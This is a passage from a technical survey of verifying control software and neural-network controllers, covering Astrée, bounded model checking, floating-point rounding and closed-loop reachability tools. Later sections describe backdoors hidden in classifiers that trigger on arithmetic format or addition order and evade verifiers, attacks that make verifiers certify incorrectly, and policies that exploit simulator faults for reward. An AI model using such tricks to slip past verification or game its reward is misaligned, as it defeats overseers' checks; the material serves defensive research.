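Intervals can lose information even with a single variable. Blanchet, Mauborgne and colleagues (2003), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, give the example of x − 0.2x, with x in [0, 1]. Subtracting [0, 0.2] from [0, 1] gives [−0.2, 1], although the true range is [0, 0.8]. Their analyser avoids this by first simplifying the expression to 0.8x, with an allowance for rounding.

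Control programs repeat the same loop for hours, so an analyser cannot follow every pass. It looks for a range that one more pass cannot leave. Suppose x starts at 5 and each pass replaces it with 0.9x + 35. If x is between 0 and 100, the next value could be 125, so that range fails. If x is between 0 and 1,000, the next value is between 35 and 935, which is still inside. This proves that x never exceeds 1,000, however long the program runs. (It actually approaches 350.)

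### Astrée and flight-control code

Blanchet and colleagues' analyser, Astrée, checks C programs for run-time errors such as overflow, division by zero and reading beyond the end of an array. They designed it for control software, which often uses digital filters to smooth signals. *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, from École Normale Supérieure, describes a filter that calculates each output as 1.5 times the previous one, minus 0.7 times the one before that, plus terms from the input. The filter is stable, but interval arithmetic cannot find a finite bound for its output, because if both earlier outputs lie between −M and M, it allows the next one to reach 2.2M or more. Astrée proves the filter stable by confining pairs of successive outputs to an ellipse instead of a rectangle, and finds that the output always stays between −1,327.05 and 1,327.05.

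With such refinements, Blanchet and colleagues reduced the number of false alarms on a 132,000-line control program from 1,200 to 11, or to 3 on some versions of the program. According to École Normale Supérieure, Astrée proved in November 2003 that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors. The analysis took 80 minutes on a PC. IEEE CSS (2019), a society of control engineers, reports that Astrée later analysed the A380's flight-control code in 14 hours with no false alarms.

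Reaching zero alarms also takes work from the user. *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, by Souyris and Delmas of Airbus, describes a program of about 200,000 lines that initially produced 467 alarms. Changing general settings reduced the number to 327. Many of these came from a function that divides by the difference between neighbouring entries in a table. Astrée's analysis had not preserved the information that the entries were neighbours, so it allowed for a difference of zero. When the engineers had Astrée analyse each table position separately, 11 alarms remained.

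At least one of the 11 alarms was real. The code added two constants and stored the result, 3,090,427,953, in a signed 32-bit integer, which is too small to hold it. Most compilers handle this harmlessly, but the C standard does not guarantee that they will. Engineers have to resolve every alarm, because one can hide another. After warning that 1/x might divide by zero, Astrée assumes that the program would have stopped there if x were zero, so it doesn't warn about a second 1/x on the next line.

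Souyris and Delmas also show an alarm for a conversion to a signed 32-bit integer, where the original floating-point number could be as large as 7 billion. A similar conversion led to the loss of the first Ariane 5. The rocket's navigation software converted a 64-bit floating-point value related to horizontal speed into a signed 16-bit integer. The value exceeded 32,767 and the conversion failed. The main and backup units ran the same software, and both shut down.

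The code came from Ariane 4, whose flight path had kept the value small. An analyser given Ariane 4's speeds would have reported no overflow, because a proof covers only the input ranges that the engineer supplies. For a simulator used in training, those ranges have to include every state that a policy could reach, including states that a sensible controller would never visit.

### Bounded model checking

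Bounded model checking looks for an actual sequence of inputs that causes a failure. It copies the control loop k times, once for each step, and writes the whole run as one logical formula. Bessa, Abreu and colleagues (2014), in *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking of Fixed-Point Digital Controllers*, use a formula that amounts to

Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ [Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ)]

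where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Start describes the permitted starting states, Step describes one pass through the loop, and Bad is true if the state violates the requirement. Step encodes the machine's arithmetic bit by bit, including rounding and wraparound. A program called a solver then searches for values that make the formula true. If it finds some, they are a failing run that an engineer can replay. If it proves that none exist, no run of up to k steps can fail.

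A drone controller shows what this can find. Chaves, Bessa and colleagues, in *DSVerifier-Aided Verification Applied to Attitude Control Software in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, tested one that calculates its output from the current input x₁ and the previous input x₀:

y = 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₀

Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so y lies between −2 and 2. For that range, a standard sizing rule gave a 16-bit fixed-point format with 14 bits after the point, which can hold values from −2 to about 1.99994. If x₀ is −1 and x₁ is 1, the output is exactly 2, which wraps around to −2 and reverses the command at full strength. At most a few of the roughly one billion possible input pairs overflow, so random testing would probably miss the fault. A solver can find it from the formula, and an engineer who tested every combination of extreme input values would find it too.

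The bound k is the method's main weakness. Suppose a controller adds up its errors in a signed 16-bit integer, and each error is between −3,000 and 3,000. Ten errors total at most 30,000, which fits, but an eleventh can bring the total to 33,000 and overflow the integer, so the check misses the overflow unless k is at least 11. Interval analysis would report it immediately, because the total can grow by 3,000 on every pass and no finite range can contain it. However, it might also report an overflow for a controller that prevents one by resetting its total every second.

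### Controllers that are stable only on paper

Fixed-point rounding can cause endless oscillation in a controller that would settle in exact arithmetic. For example, if a controller multiplies its previous output by −15/16 at each step, the output should shrink towards zero. But if the processor rounds each result to the nearest 1/16, an output of 4/16 becomes −4/16 instead of −3.75/16. The next result rounds back to 4/16, so the output swings between 0.25 and −0.25 indefinitely. Engineers call this a limit cycle. *Verifying Fixed-Point Digital Filters using SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking* describes one in a similarly simple filter.

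In that 2013 paper, the filter's coefficient is 0.5 and its output starts to repeat after the second step.

A short search can prove that such an oscillation never ends. If the input is constant and the controller returns to exactly the same internal state, its behavior must repeat. The solver therefore only has to find a state that recurs within k steps. Wraparound can also sustain a limit cycle, usually a larger one. Saturation prevents limit cycles caused by wraparound but not those caused by rounding.

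Rounding a controller's coefficients can do more damage than rounding its outputs. Bessa and colleagues designed controllers for a ball that rolls along a tilting beam. One controller's formula had a double zero at z = 1, which had to cancel a matching term in the plant exactly. Small changes in the coefficients can move a double zero a long way. Changing (z − 1)² to (z − 1)² − 0.0001 moves the zeros to 0.99 and 1.01, a shift 100 times larger than the change in the coefficient. The system looked stable in an ordinary floating-point simulation, but when the researchers rounded the coefficients to fixed point, the zeros no longer cancelled and the system failed the stability check.

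DSVerifier automates these checks. An engineer enters the controller's coefficients, number format and input range. The tool then generates C code that includes the requirements and passes it to a bounded model checker. Chaves and colleagues used it on ten controllers for a quadcopter's roll, pitch and yaw. They produced 84 versions by varying the number format and the order of operations, and limited each check to an hour.

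| Requirement | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 or 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overflow, with wraparound | 24 violations, 0 timeouts | 24 violations, 1 timeout | 24 violations, 4 timeouts |
| No overflow, with saturation | 27 violations, 0 timeouts | 32 violations, 0 timeouts | 29 violations, 3 timeouts |
| No limit cycle | 36 violations, 1 timeout | 29 violations, 8 timeouts | 0 violations, 84 timeouts |

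The saturation check found more overflows because it also examined intermediate results. One controller needed at least 17 bits but the hardware had only 16, so all nine of its versions overflowed. American Fuzzy Lop, a widely used fuzzer, found no violations in the same programs within the time limits.

Raising the bound from k = 10 to k = 20 did not help. The solver ran out of time on every limit-cycle check and missed some overflows it had found at k = 10. Several of the controllers act every 20 milliseconds, so ten steps cover only a fifth of a second of flight. The researchers also tried k-induction, which would remove the bound by proving that any k safe steps must lead to another safe one, but it did not prove any version correct.

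### How far rounding errors can add up

A program that never overflows can still give a wrong answer. In an example from École Normale Supérieure, a program adds 1 to a large number, subtracts 1 from the same number, and then subtracts the second result from the first. The answer should be 2, but the program prints 134,217,728. The large number, 2⁵⁰ + 2²⁶, lies exactly halfway between two neighbouring 32-bit floats, so when the program stores the two results as 32-bit floats, the first rounds up and the second rounds down.

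Numerical analysts can bound such errors in advance. One 32-bit addition changes its result by at most one part in 2²⁴, barring overflow. For a sum of n numbers, the total error is therefore at most about

(n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

If an episode has 10,000 steps and each reward is between −1 and 1, rounding can change the return by at most about 6 points. With a 64-bit running total, the bound falls to about a hundred-millionth of a point.

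A proven bound on rounding error is especially useful against an optimiser, because it holds even if a policy learns to make all the errors have the same sign. If a proof limits the error to 0.01 points in every possible episode, no policy can gain more than 0.01 points per episode from rounding, however long it trains. Tools such as Daisy, FPTaylor and Fluctuat calculate bounds for more complicated formulas.

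The bounds are less useful for long simulations. In the double-pendulum comparison described earlier, a difference in the last digit grew tenfold every 32 steps, so any valid bound has to grow at least as fast. Conditional statements in the code are also a problem, because a tiny error can change whether the simulator registers a foot as touching the ground.

The Patriot missile battery that failed in 1991 shows how a small error can build up. Its clock counted tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Binary cannot represent 0.1 exactly, and the stored value was too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours the count had reached 3.6 million, so the calculated time was off by about 0.34 seconds. An incoming missile travels more than 500 metres in that time. The errors would mostly have cancelled if every calculation had used the same value, but an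 update had corrected the value in only some calculations. People wrote both this software and Ariane 5's without any machine learning, and ordinary operation triggered the faults.

### What the compiler changes

Most of these analyses examine source code, but the processor runs the compiler's translation of it. Many processors can calculate a × b + c in one operation that rounds once instead of twice. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 4,097 × 4,097 rounds to 16,785,408, so subtracting 16,785,408 gives 0. The combined operation keeps the exact product, 16,785,409, and gives 1. A proof that assumes two roundings may not hold for a program that rounds once. Blanchet and colleagues therefore say the compiler must not use the combined operation where it could change a result.

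Jiang, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *BMOA*, measured such effects on six small numerical programs. They compared a strict build, which keeps the calculation as written, with builds that allowed various optimisations. Of 63 combinations of program, input and optimisation, 20 gave a different result from the strict build, with 16 closer to the correct value and 4 further away. For one sum whose correct answer was 1,952, the strict build gave 61 and a build that reordered the additions gave 992. They chose inputs especially sensitive to rounding and used only one family of compilers on one type of processor, so the results do not show how common the problem is.

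An improvement in accuracy can still invalidate a proof, because the proof describes a different calculation. A more dangerous but common compiler option tells the compiler to assume that NaN and infinity never occur, which allows it to delete checks for them. Jiang and colleagues saw no change from this option, but their test inputs were ordinary numbers. Engineers who rely on a proof should specify the compiler version and settings it assumes, and build the software they run with the same ones.

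### Analysing the simulator and the scoring code

The simulator and scoring code need the same analysis that aircraft makers apply to flight code, even though a team may see little reason to analyse software that never runs on an aircraft. In Feldt's experiment, the overflow was in the simulator, so proving the brake controller free of run-time errors would not have revealed it. If the policy is a neural network, it needs separate analysis tools.

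The scoring code is the easiest place to start because it is often short and an engineer can state the range of every input. If the engineer specifies that a robot can use up to 40,000 units of energy in an episode, an analyser will report that a signed 16-bit penalty might overflow. The same method works for unit conversions, limit checks and the code that ends an episode.

A large physics engine is much harder to verify. According to École Normale Supérieure, Astrée does not accept programs that allocate memory as they run or contain functions that call themselves. Physics engines often allocate more memory as the number of contacts grows, and many are written in C++ or in languages for graphics processors. Bounded model checking looks even less practical, because DSVerifier ran out of time on 20 steps of a controller with a handful of variables. A simulated humanoid has dozens of joints,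 and its contact solver may repeat its calculation many times per step.

Graphics processors run thousands of calculations in parallel, which changes the order of additions and can change the result. In one example from *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection* (2026), a sum came to 799.969 on an ordinary processor and 794.618 on a graphics processor. Weather models, which are also large physical simulations, have the same problem. *Performance Portability Explained* (2026) found that two compilers evaluated a + b + c in different orders in a weather model, and calls identical results unattainable, especially on graphics processors. *Validation-Centric AI-Assisted GPU Porting of a 250,000+ Line Legacy Weather Simulation Code* (2026) recommends testing both individual routines and the whole program, because a difference that looks harmless in one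 routine can build up over time, but such tests do not prove that the code is free of these errors.

The bound on a sum given above holds for every order of addition, so a proof can use it even when a graphics processor adds the numbers in a different order on each run. For a million positive 32-bit numbers, the bound allows an error of about 6%, which is too loose for most purposes. Keeping the total in 64 bits reduces the bound to about one part in nine billion, but 64-bit arithmetic is much slower on many graphics processors.

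For now, a team could reasonably analyse all of the scoring code and then individual routines of the physics engine, starting with those that divide, convert between number formats or multiply large quantities. Even a complete proof that the engine has no run-time errors would leave many exploits possible. Explicit Euler integration adds energy without causing a run-time error, and so did the PhysX threshold that made cans fly out of baskets. To catch the PhysX fault, a team would have had to specify another requirement, such as that the reported distance between two objects is always close to the true distance, and try to prove it for the routine that measures distance.

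## Verifying neural-network controllers in closed loop

A code analyser can show that the program running a policy never overflows, but not that the policy's commands are safe. People can't check a neural network by reading its rules, because each command depends on thousands of weights. Network verifiers instead calculate which outputs the network can produce from a set of inputs. A closed-loop verifier combines this calculation with equations for the plant, and can prove that every run from a given set of starting states stays safe for a stated time.

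### Bounding a network's output

Many of the networks that verifiers analyse use the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Consider a tiny policy with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units and a brake command u:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(x + 1)

u = h₂ − h₁

Suppose the command u must never exceed 1.5. Interval arithmetic puts h₁ between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 2, so it puts u between −1 and 2 and cannot prove the requirement. The true range of u is 0 to 1, because u equals x + 1 when x is negative and 1 otherwise. As with x − 0.2x, the computed range is too wide because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on x.

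Linear bounds keep that connection. Since x + 1 is never negative here, h₂ is simply x + 1. The other unit may be on or off, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines:

x ≤ h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2

Substituting these into the formula for u gives

u ≤ (x + 1) − x = 1

u ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0

which proves the requirement. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, apply the same idea to large networks. Their verifier, GPUPoly, starts with a bound on one unit and substitutes backwards, layer by layer, until the bound depends only on the inputs. It can prove that small changes to an image do not alter the label given by a 34-layer network with about a million neurons, and takes about 34.5 milliseconds.

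In most networks the straight lines leave some slack, so the verifier may fail to prove a true requirement. It can then split the inputs into smaller sets. Splitting the example at x = 0 settles whether h₁ is on or off, and the network is exactly linear in each half. A complete verifier keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample. This can take a very long time, because each undecided ReLU may double the number of cases, and 50 of them could produce about 10¹⁵ cases.

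### Following the plant

Whether a command is safe depends on the plant's state. Closed-loop verifiers therefore compute the reachable set, which is all the states the plant can enter. They start with a set of states and bound the policy's actions over that set. They then advance the plant's equations by one control period for every combination of state and action. The result encloses every state the plant could be in at the end of the period, and the next cycle starts from that enclosure. If no enclosure contains an unsafe state, either during a control period or at its end, the policy is safe for the time covered.

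The enclosures can grow even when the true set of reachable states shrinks. Suppose a policy halves a position error x at every step by applying u = −0.5x, so that the new error is x + u. Errors that start between 0.9 and 1.1 lie between 0.45 and 0.55 after one step. A verifier that bounds u between −0.55 and −0.45, then adds it to x as if the two were unrelated, gets a range from 0.35 to 0.65. After ten steps, the width of its range is about 11.5, while the true width is about 0.0002.

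Some methods assume that the policy could output its extreme values at every state, according to *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021). Better tools propagate formulas that link the action to the state. CROWN-Reach, for example, combines linear bounds on the network with polynomial approximations of the plant's motion, each with a guaranteed limit on its error.

### What current tools can prove

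The yearly ARCH-COMP competition also has a category for neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on twelve benchmarks. The table shows six of the benchmarks.

| Task | State variables | Time covered | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping a safe distance | 6 | 5 s | 50 | Proved by all four tools in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
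| Airplane staying level and on course | 12 | 2 s | 20 | Violation found by three tools in 2 to 7 seconds |
| Quadrotor settling at a set height | 12 | 5 s | 50 | Proved by CORA in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 6 s | 30 | Proved by CROWN-Reach in 135 seconds and CORA in 412 |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 10 s | 500 | Proved by CORA for a smaller set of starting states |
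| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | Unsolved |

The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Even so, how hard they are to verify depends heavily on the size of the starting set. CROWN-Reach had to divide the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 pieces. A third tool, JuliaReach, could prove the requirement only when each of the six uncertain starting values was limited to a hundredth of its original range, or a trillionth of the original volume overall. CORA's smaller set for the cart covered 40% of the range in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of the volume.

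The docking policy, trained with reinforcement learning, appears to control the spacecraft well in simulations, but CORA's reachable set grows until it is useless. Sasaki and colleagues blame the safety requirement, a speed limit that rises with distance from the target. The narrow margin between the starting speed and the limit may be another difficulty. The fastest permitted starting speed is about 0.396 metres per second, and the limit at the nearest starting point is about 0.403, so even a small overestimate of the speed looks like a violation.

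The training method can make a policy easier to verify. For the obstacle task, the organisers supplied one policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and another trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the ordinary policy in 412 seconds and the set-trained one in 2.3 seconds.

These tools can also confirm failures. When CORA finds a violation in an ordinary simulation, it repeats the run with guaranteed bounds to rule out the false failures that integration error can cause.

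None of the twelve plants involves contact, such as feet striking the ground or bodies colliding. Contact changes the equations of motion abruptly, and a verifier may have to follow several possible sequences of contacts at once. The walking robots and physics-engine exploits described earlier are therefore well beyond what these benchmarks test.

### Which simulator faults a proof can catch

Verification against the intended plant model rejects an unsafe policy regardless of which fault in the training simulator produced it. Suppose a policy learned to brake so hard that the simulator's force calculation overflowed to zero. The verifier calculates the force from the plant's equations, finds that it can reach 5,000 kN, and reports a violation of the 360 kN limit. The engineers don't need to know about the overflow or have access to the simulator's code.

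This works only if the model doesn't have the same fault. A verifier that uses exact real arithmetic removes some faults, because a formula that overflows in floating-point arithmetic has the correct value there. Errors in the formula itself remain. If an engineer copies a wrong unit, a missing collision or a coarse integration method from the simulator into the verifier's model, the proof will apply to the faulty plant.

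Explicit Euler integration is a realistic example, because the ARCH-COMP organisers use it for the discrete-time versions of their benchmarks. Suppose the weight on a spring from the earlier example, with ω = 10, starts motionless 1 metre from its resting point. The real weight can never move further out than 1 metre, but with explicit Euler steps of 0.01 seconds the modelled weight reaches about 1.6 metres within a second. A verifier given those equations could correctly prove that the modelled weight reaches 1.5 metres, although the real one cannot. If the requirement were instead to stay within 1.2 metres, the same fault would cause a false alarm.

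The model must also describe how the controller connects to the plant. In the competition's pendulum task, three tools proved that a policy met its requirement when it updated its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, models the command as changing continuously, and it found a violation. In a collision-avoidance task, one starting climb rate was safe if the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, but unsafe if the pilot chose the worst of them.

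A safety proof does not show that a policy does its job. For example, a walking robot that lies still satisfies a requirement never to fall. To catch a policy that stays safe but earns its reward through a simulator fault, engineers also have to specify what the policy must achieve, such as reaching a particular place within ten seconds.

### The floating-point gap

Most network verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its results. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists CORA and the verifier that CROWN-Reach extends among the tools that make this assumption. CORA's and CROWN-Reach's proofs about the quadrotor therefore apply to an idealised version of its policy that computes without rounding.

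Rounding can break simple mathematical properties. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. At the second input, the denominator is just above 16, where representable numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below 16, so it is rounded up by enough to lower the result.

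For a policy that outputs a torque, engineers can allow for rounding errors by having the verifier add a small uncertainty, say ±0.0001, to every command, provided they prove that the rounding error is no larger than that. Rounding can have a larger effect on a policy that chooses between separate commands. The competition's collision-avoidance policy issues the highest-scoring of nine instructions, so if "climb" and "descend" are almost tied, a tiny error can reverse the instruction. Image classifiers choose labels in the same way, and most experiments on the floating-point gap use them.

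Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that checks whether any image within a given distance of the original would receive a different label. They trained small classifiers on MNIST's handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify only just declared it safe, then used the verifier to find the nearby image that came closest to changing the label. Finally, they added random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, until rounding errors made the network give a different label.

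The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which combined 32 images from each of two datasets with five ways of computing the network. CIFAR-10 accounted for 66 of the successes. The most vulnerable computation was Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, where the attack succeeded in 32 of 64 cases.

An incomplete verifier, CROWN, did better because its looser bounds left a safety margin. It certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard then built a network to make CROWN certify incorrectly. In exact arithmetic, one unit's input could reach zero but not exceed it, so the unit never switched on. In practice, rounding errors switched it on and changed the label in all five implementations.

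Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that more careful arithmetic inside the verifier is not enough. A verifier can correctly bound a network's output in exact arithmetic and still be wrong about the deployed network, whose output depends on the number format and the order of operations. They prove this for sums, which every network contains, and demonstrate it by hiding backdoors in an MNIST classifier.

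One backdoor calculates 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The network uses the result to switch to wrong labels in the chosen format, where its accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 98.11% in the other. Three more backdoors detect the order of addition. The hardest to verify adds 512 ones to 2⁵³ and then subtracts 2⁵³. Adding the ones together first gives 512, but starting with 2⁵³ gives 0 because each 1 is lost to rounding.

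The researchers ran the order-dependent networks in eight settings, which differed in software library, processor and number of images processed at once. They also tested ten verifier configurations on all four kinds of backdoor.

| Backdoor's trigger | Settings that activated it | Verifier configurations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 1 of 2 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to bound | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
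| Order of addition, harder to bound | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest to bound | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

Ordinary choices, such as batch size, were enough to trigger a backdoor. On the same graphics processor, with the same library, one network scored 0.11% when it classified images one at a time and 98.11% when it classified ten at a time. The hardest backdoor never activated in these settings, so the verifiers' failure to detect it had no effect there. Szász and colleagues reply that engineers can rarely list every order of operations a complicated system might use.

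The problem is much smaller if the deployed computation is deterministic. Bounds are then sound if the verifier follows the same order of operations and accounts for the same precision and rounding. An embedded controller that runs fixed code on a single processor core may come close to being deterministic, but a policy that runs on a graphics processor may not.

### Making the proof cover the arithmetic

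One remedy is to round every interval outwards. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 becomes the interval from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218, which contains both the exact answer and the rounded one. GPUPoly does this, and also slightly widens the terms of each sum to allow for different orders of addition. Müller and colleagues report that this doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of floating-point operations. They say the result covers every order, but Szász and colleagues prove that such widening does not always do so. Szász and colleagues did not test GPUPoly itself, but DeepPoly, the slower verifier on which it is based, missed the hardest backdoor.

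Outward rounding can also make the bounds too wide to use. Murray ran GPUPoly's 32-bit analysis on five image classifiers. On four of them it verified at most 0.02% of the test images.

Another option is to give the network's C code to a general software verifier, such as a bounded model checker. Manino and colleagues tried eight such tools on 912 small programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, and left the rest undecided. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

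Quantised networks, which store their numbers in a few bits, avoid some of these difficulties. If the calculations use integers and nothing overflows, the order of addition makes no difference. An exact proof still takes a lot of computation. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, show that checking such a network bit by bit is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Checking the idealised network is in NP, a class computer scientists believe is easier. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) finds that the floating-point problem can also be solved with a reasonable amount of memory if the format's exponent has a fixed size.

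Engineers can exhaustively test a controller that has few inputs. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) adds a first layer that rounds each input to one of a limited set of values, then runs the network on every combination. If these runs use the hardware and software that will control the machine, the results include every rounding error. The method works for any type of network, but the number of runs grows quickly with the number of inputs. Three inputs with 1,000 values each require a billion runs, and a fourth would raise that to a trillion.

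*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) extends this approach to the closed loop. ACAS Xu is the drone version of ACAS X, and its designers considered using neural networks to compress its large tables of instructions. The method divides the states into cells and works backwards from collisions to check whether any permitted starting state leads to one. If it cannot prove safety, it makes the cells smaller until it finds a case where the original, unrounded system fails. It found such cases in the early prototype.

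It takes less computation to verify the original network and then bound how far quantisation can change its output. If the original keeps a command at least 0.5 below its limit and quantisation changes the command by at most 0.1, the quantised policy also keeps it below the limit. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) calculates such bounds, treating rounding and saturation together. On ACAS Xu networks with small input ranges, its bounds were about 70–85% narrower than those of an earlier tool, QEBVerif, and took 65–80% less time to compute. For larger input ranges, QEBVerif's bounds were narrower.

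Murray's method separates rounding from the rest of the proof. Let m be the winning label's lead over a rival, and let L be the most that this lead can change per unit of change in the input. In exact arithmetic, no input within a distance ε can change the label if m > Lε. Murray adds a bound E on the total effect of rounding, both at the original input and anywhere within that distance:

m > Lε + E

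With m = 0.5, L = 2 and ε = 0.2, the exact check passes because 0.5 is greater than Lε = 0.4. If E is 0.15, the new check fails. The method also confirms that no intermediate result can overflow. Running the network once in 64-bit arithmetic gives a tighter value of E for a particular input.

The table shows the share of test inputs that Murray could certify for four of the six networks. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, and HIGGS contains measurements from particle physics.

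| Dataset | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for 32-bit rounding | With the extra 64-bit run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| HIGGS | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The method needed a one-off calculation of between 5 seconds and about 3 minutes for each network, then at most 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. It certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic because the bound on rounding became too large. A proof checker has confirmed Murray's theorems but not the Python program that applies them, and the theorems do not cover specialised hardware that combines or reorders operations. The method checks one decision at a time, so to use it in a control loop, a team would have to pass its rounding bound to a reachability tool at every step.

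### Would a trained policy land in the gap?

Murray's experiments also provide the best evidence on whether ordinary training produces networks that exploit rounding. Murray applied a formally verified certifier that assumes exact arithmetic to three naturally trained classifiers. An automated search for images that would disprove each certificate found none at the distances normally used for these networks. Counterexamples existed for specially chosen inputs, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice.

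Murray then deliberately altered the networks. In the MNIST network, the change added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect at the output. These changes cancel in exact arithmetic, but the large numbers made rounding errors about a million times bigger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but the search now disproved 24 of the 9,549 certificates. Similar changes led to 204 false certificates (2.5% of the total) for a network that classifies clothing and 370 (7.9%) for a CIFAR-10 network.

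Ordinary training is unlikely to create such cancelling constants. Backpropagation does not account for rounding, and training normally includes no verifier, so a policy is not rewarded for misleading one. For a 32-bit policy trained this way, an error in the plant model is probably a much greater risk than an error in the network's arithmetic.

Evolution strategies might produce controllers that compute through floating-point underflow, since Foerster used them to train a digit classifier that does. A verifier that assumed exact arithmetic would draw wrong conclusions about that classifier's behaviour. However, Foerster had scaled the numbers to make underflow likely, and nobody has shown a controller learning to use underflow without such help.

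A controller may also operate closer to its limits than a classifier does. Most test images in Murray's experiments passed by a wide margin, but a policy rewarded for speed may learn to hold the plant right at a safety limit, where small errors matter. Lower precision makes those errors larger. In 16-bit arithmetic, Murray found counterexamples at distances of up to 0.009, several thousand times further than in 32-bit arithmetic. None of these experiments used a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so it is unknown how often one would end up in such a gap.

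The risk rises if a team uses the verifier to select policies. Suppose the team trains 1,000 policies and 10 are safe, and the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of the unsafe ones. About 10 unsafe policies will pass along with the 10 safe ones, so about half of the accepted policies will be unsafe. Training a policy to satisfy the verifier could make this worse, as with Pan and colleagues' detectors. A team can guard against this by keeping a second verifier out of training and selection, and by searching for counterexamples on the hardware that will run the policy.

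## Guards at run time and the case for certification

Proofs and tests can reject a policy that exploits a fault, but the team must then train another, which may exploit the same fault. Some changes to training make exploits less likely, and guards in the finished machine limit the damage if one still occurs.

### Varying the simulator

Domain randomisation gives the policy a slightly different simulator in each episode. The software draws settings such as friction, mass and motor delay from chosen ranges, and training maximises the average score over all of them:

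E_ξ[Ĵ_ξ(π)]

where ξ stands for the settings. Roboticists mainly use this method to prepare a policy for a real robot whose properties they have measured imprecisely. It also weakens exploits that need exact conditions.

Suppose a walking robot can gain 1,000 points by landing its feet in a rhythm that makes the simulated floor throw it forwards. The trick works in 5% of the variants, and in the rest it makes the robot stumble and lose 100 points. The average gain is 0.05 × 1,000 − 0.95 × 100 = −45, so the robot learns to avoid the trick. If the gain were 10,000 points, the average would be +405 and the robot would learn to use it. Ranking policies by median score across the variants would remove this incentive, because a trick that fails in 95% of them does not raise the median.

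Randomisation does not help against a fault present in every variant. Changing the aircraft's mass or the cable's friction would not have repaired the overflow in Feldt's simulator. Varying the time step, the number format or the physics engine covers more faults. A policy with memory can also get around randomisation by testing how its simulated body responds, then exploiting the fault only in variants where that works. In the example, that would turn an average loss of 45 points into a gain of up to 50.

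### Filtering the training data

Another approach is to check whether a surprising reward would teach the policy something useful. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents such a check for algorithms that store transitions (the state, action, reward and next state) and train on them repeatedly.

A neural network first learns to predict rewards from data that contain no exploits. When a new reward differs from the prediction by at least a set threshold, the method makes two copies of the learner. It trains one copy with the new transition and the other without it, for the same number of steps. It then estimates the return of each resulting policy as

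Ĝ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the predicted rewards over n steps, Q is the learner's current estimate of the reward after that, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The learner keeps the transition only if the copy trained on it scores at least as high as the other copy. Otherwise it discards the transition and restarts the episode.

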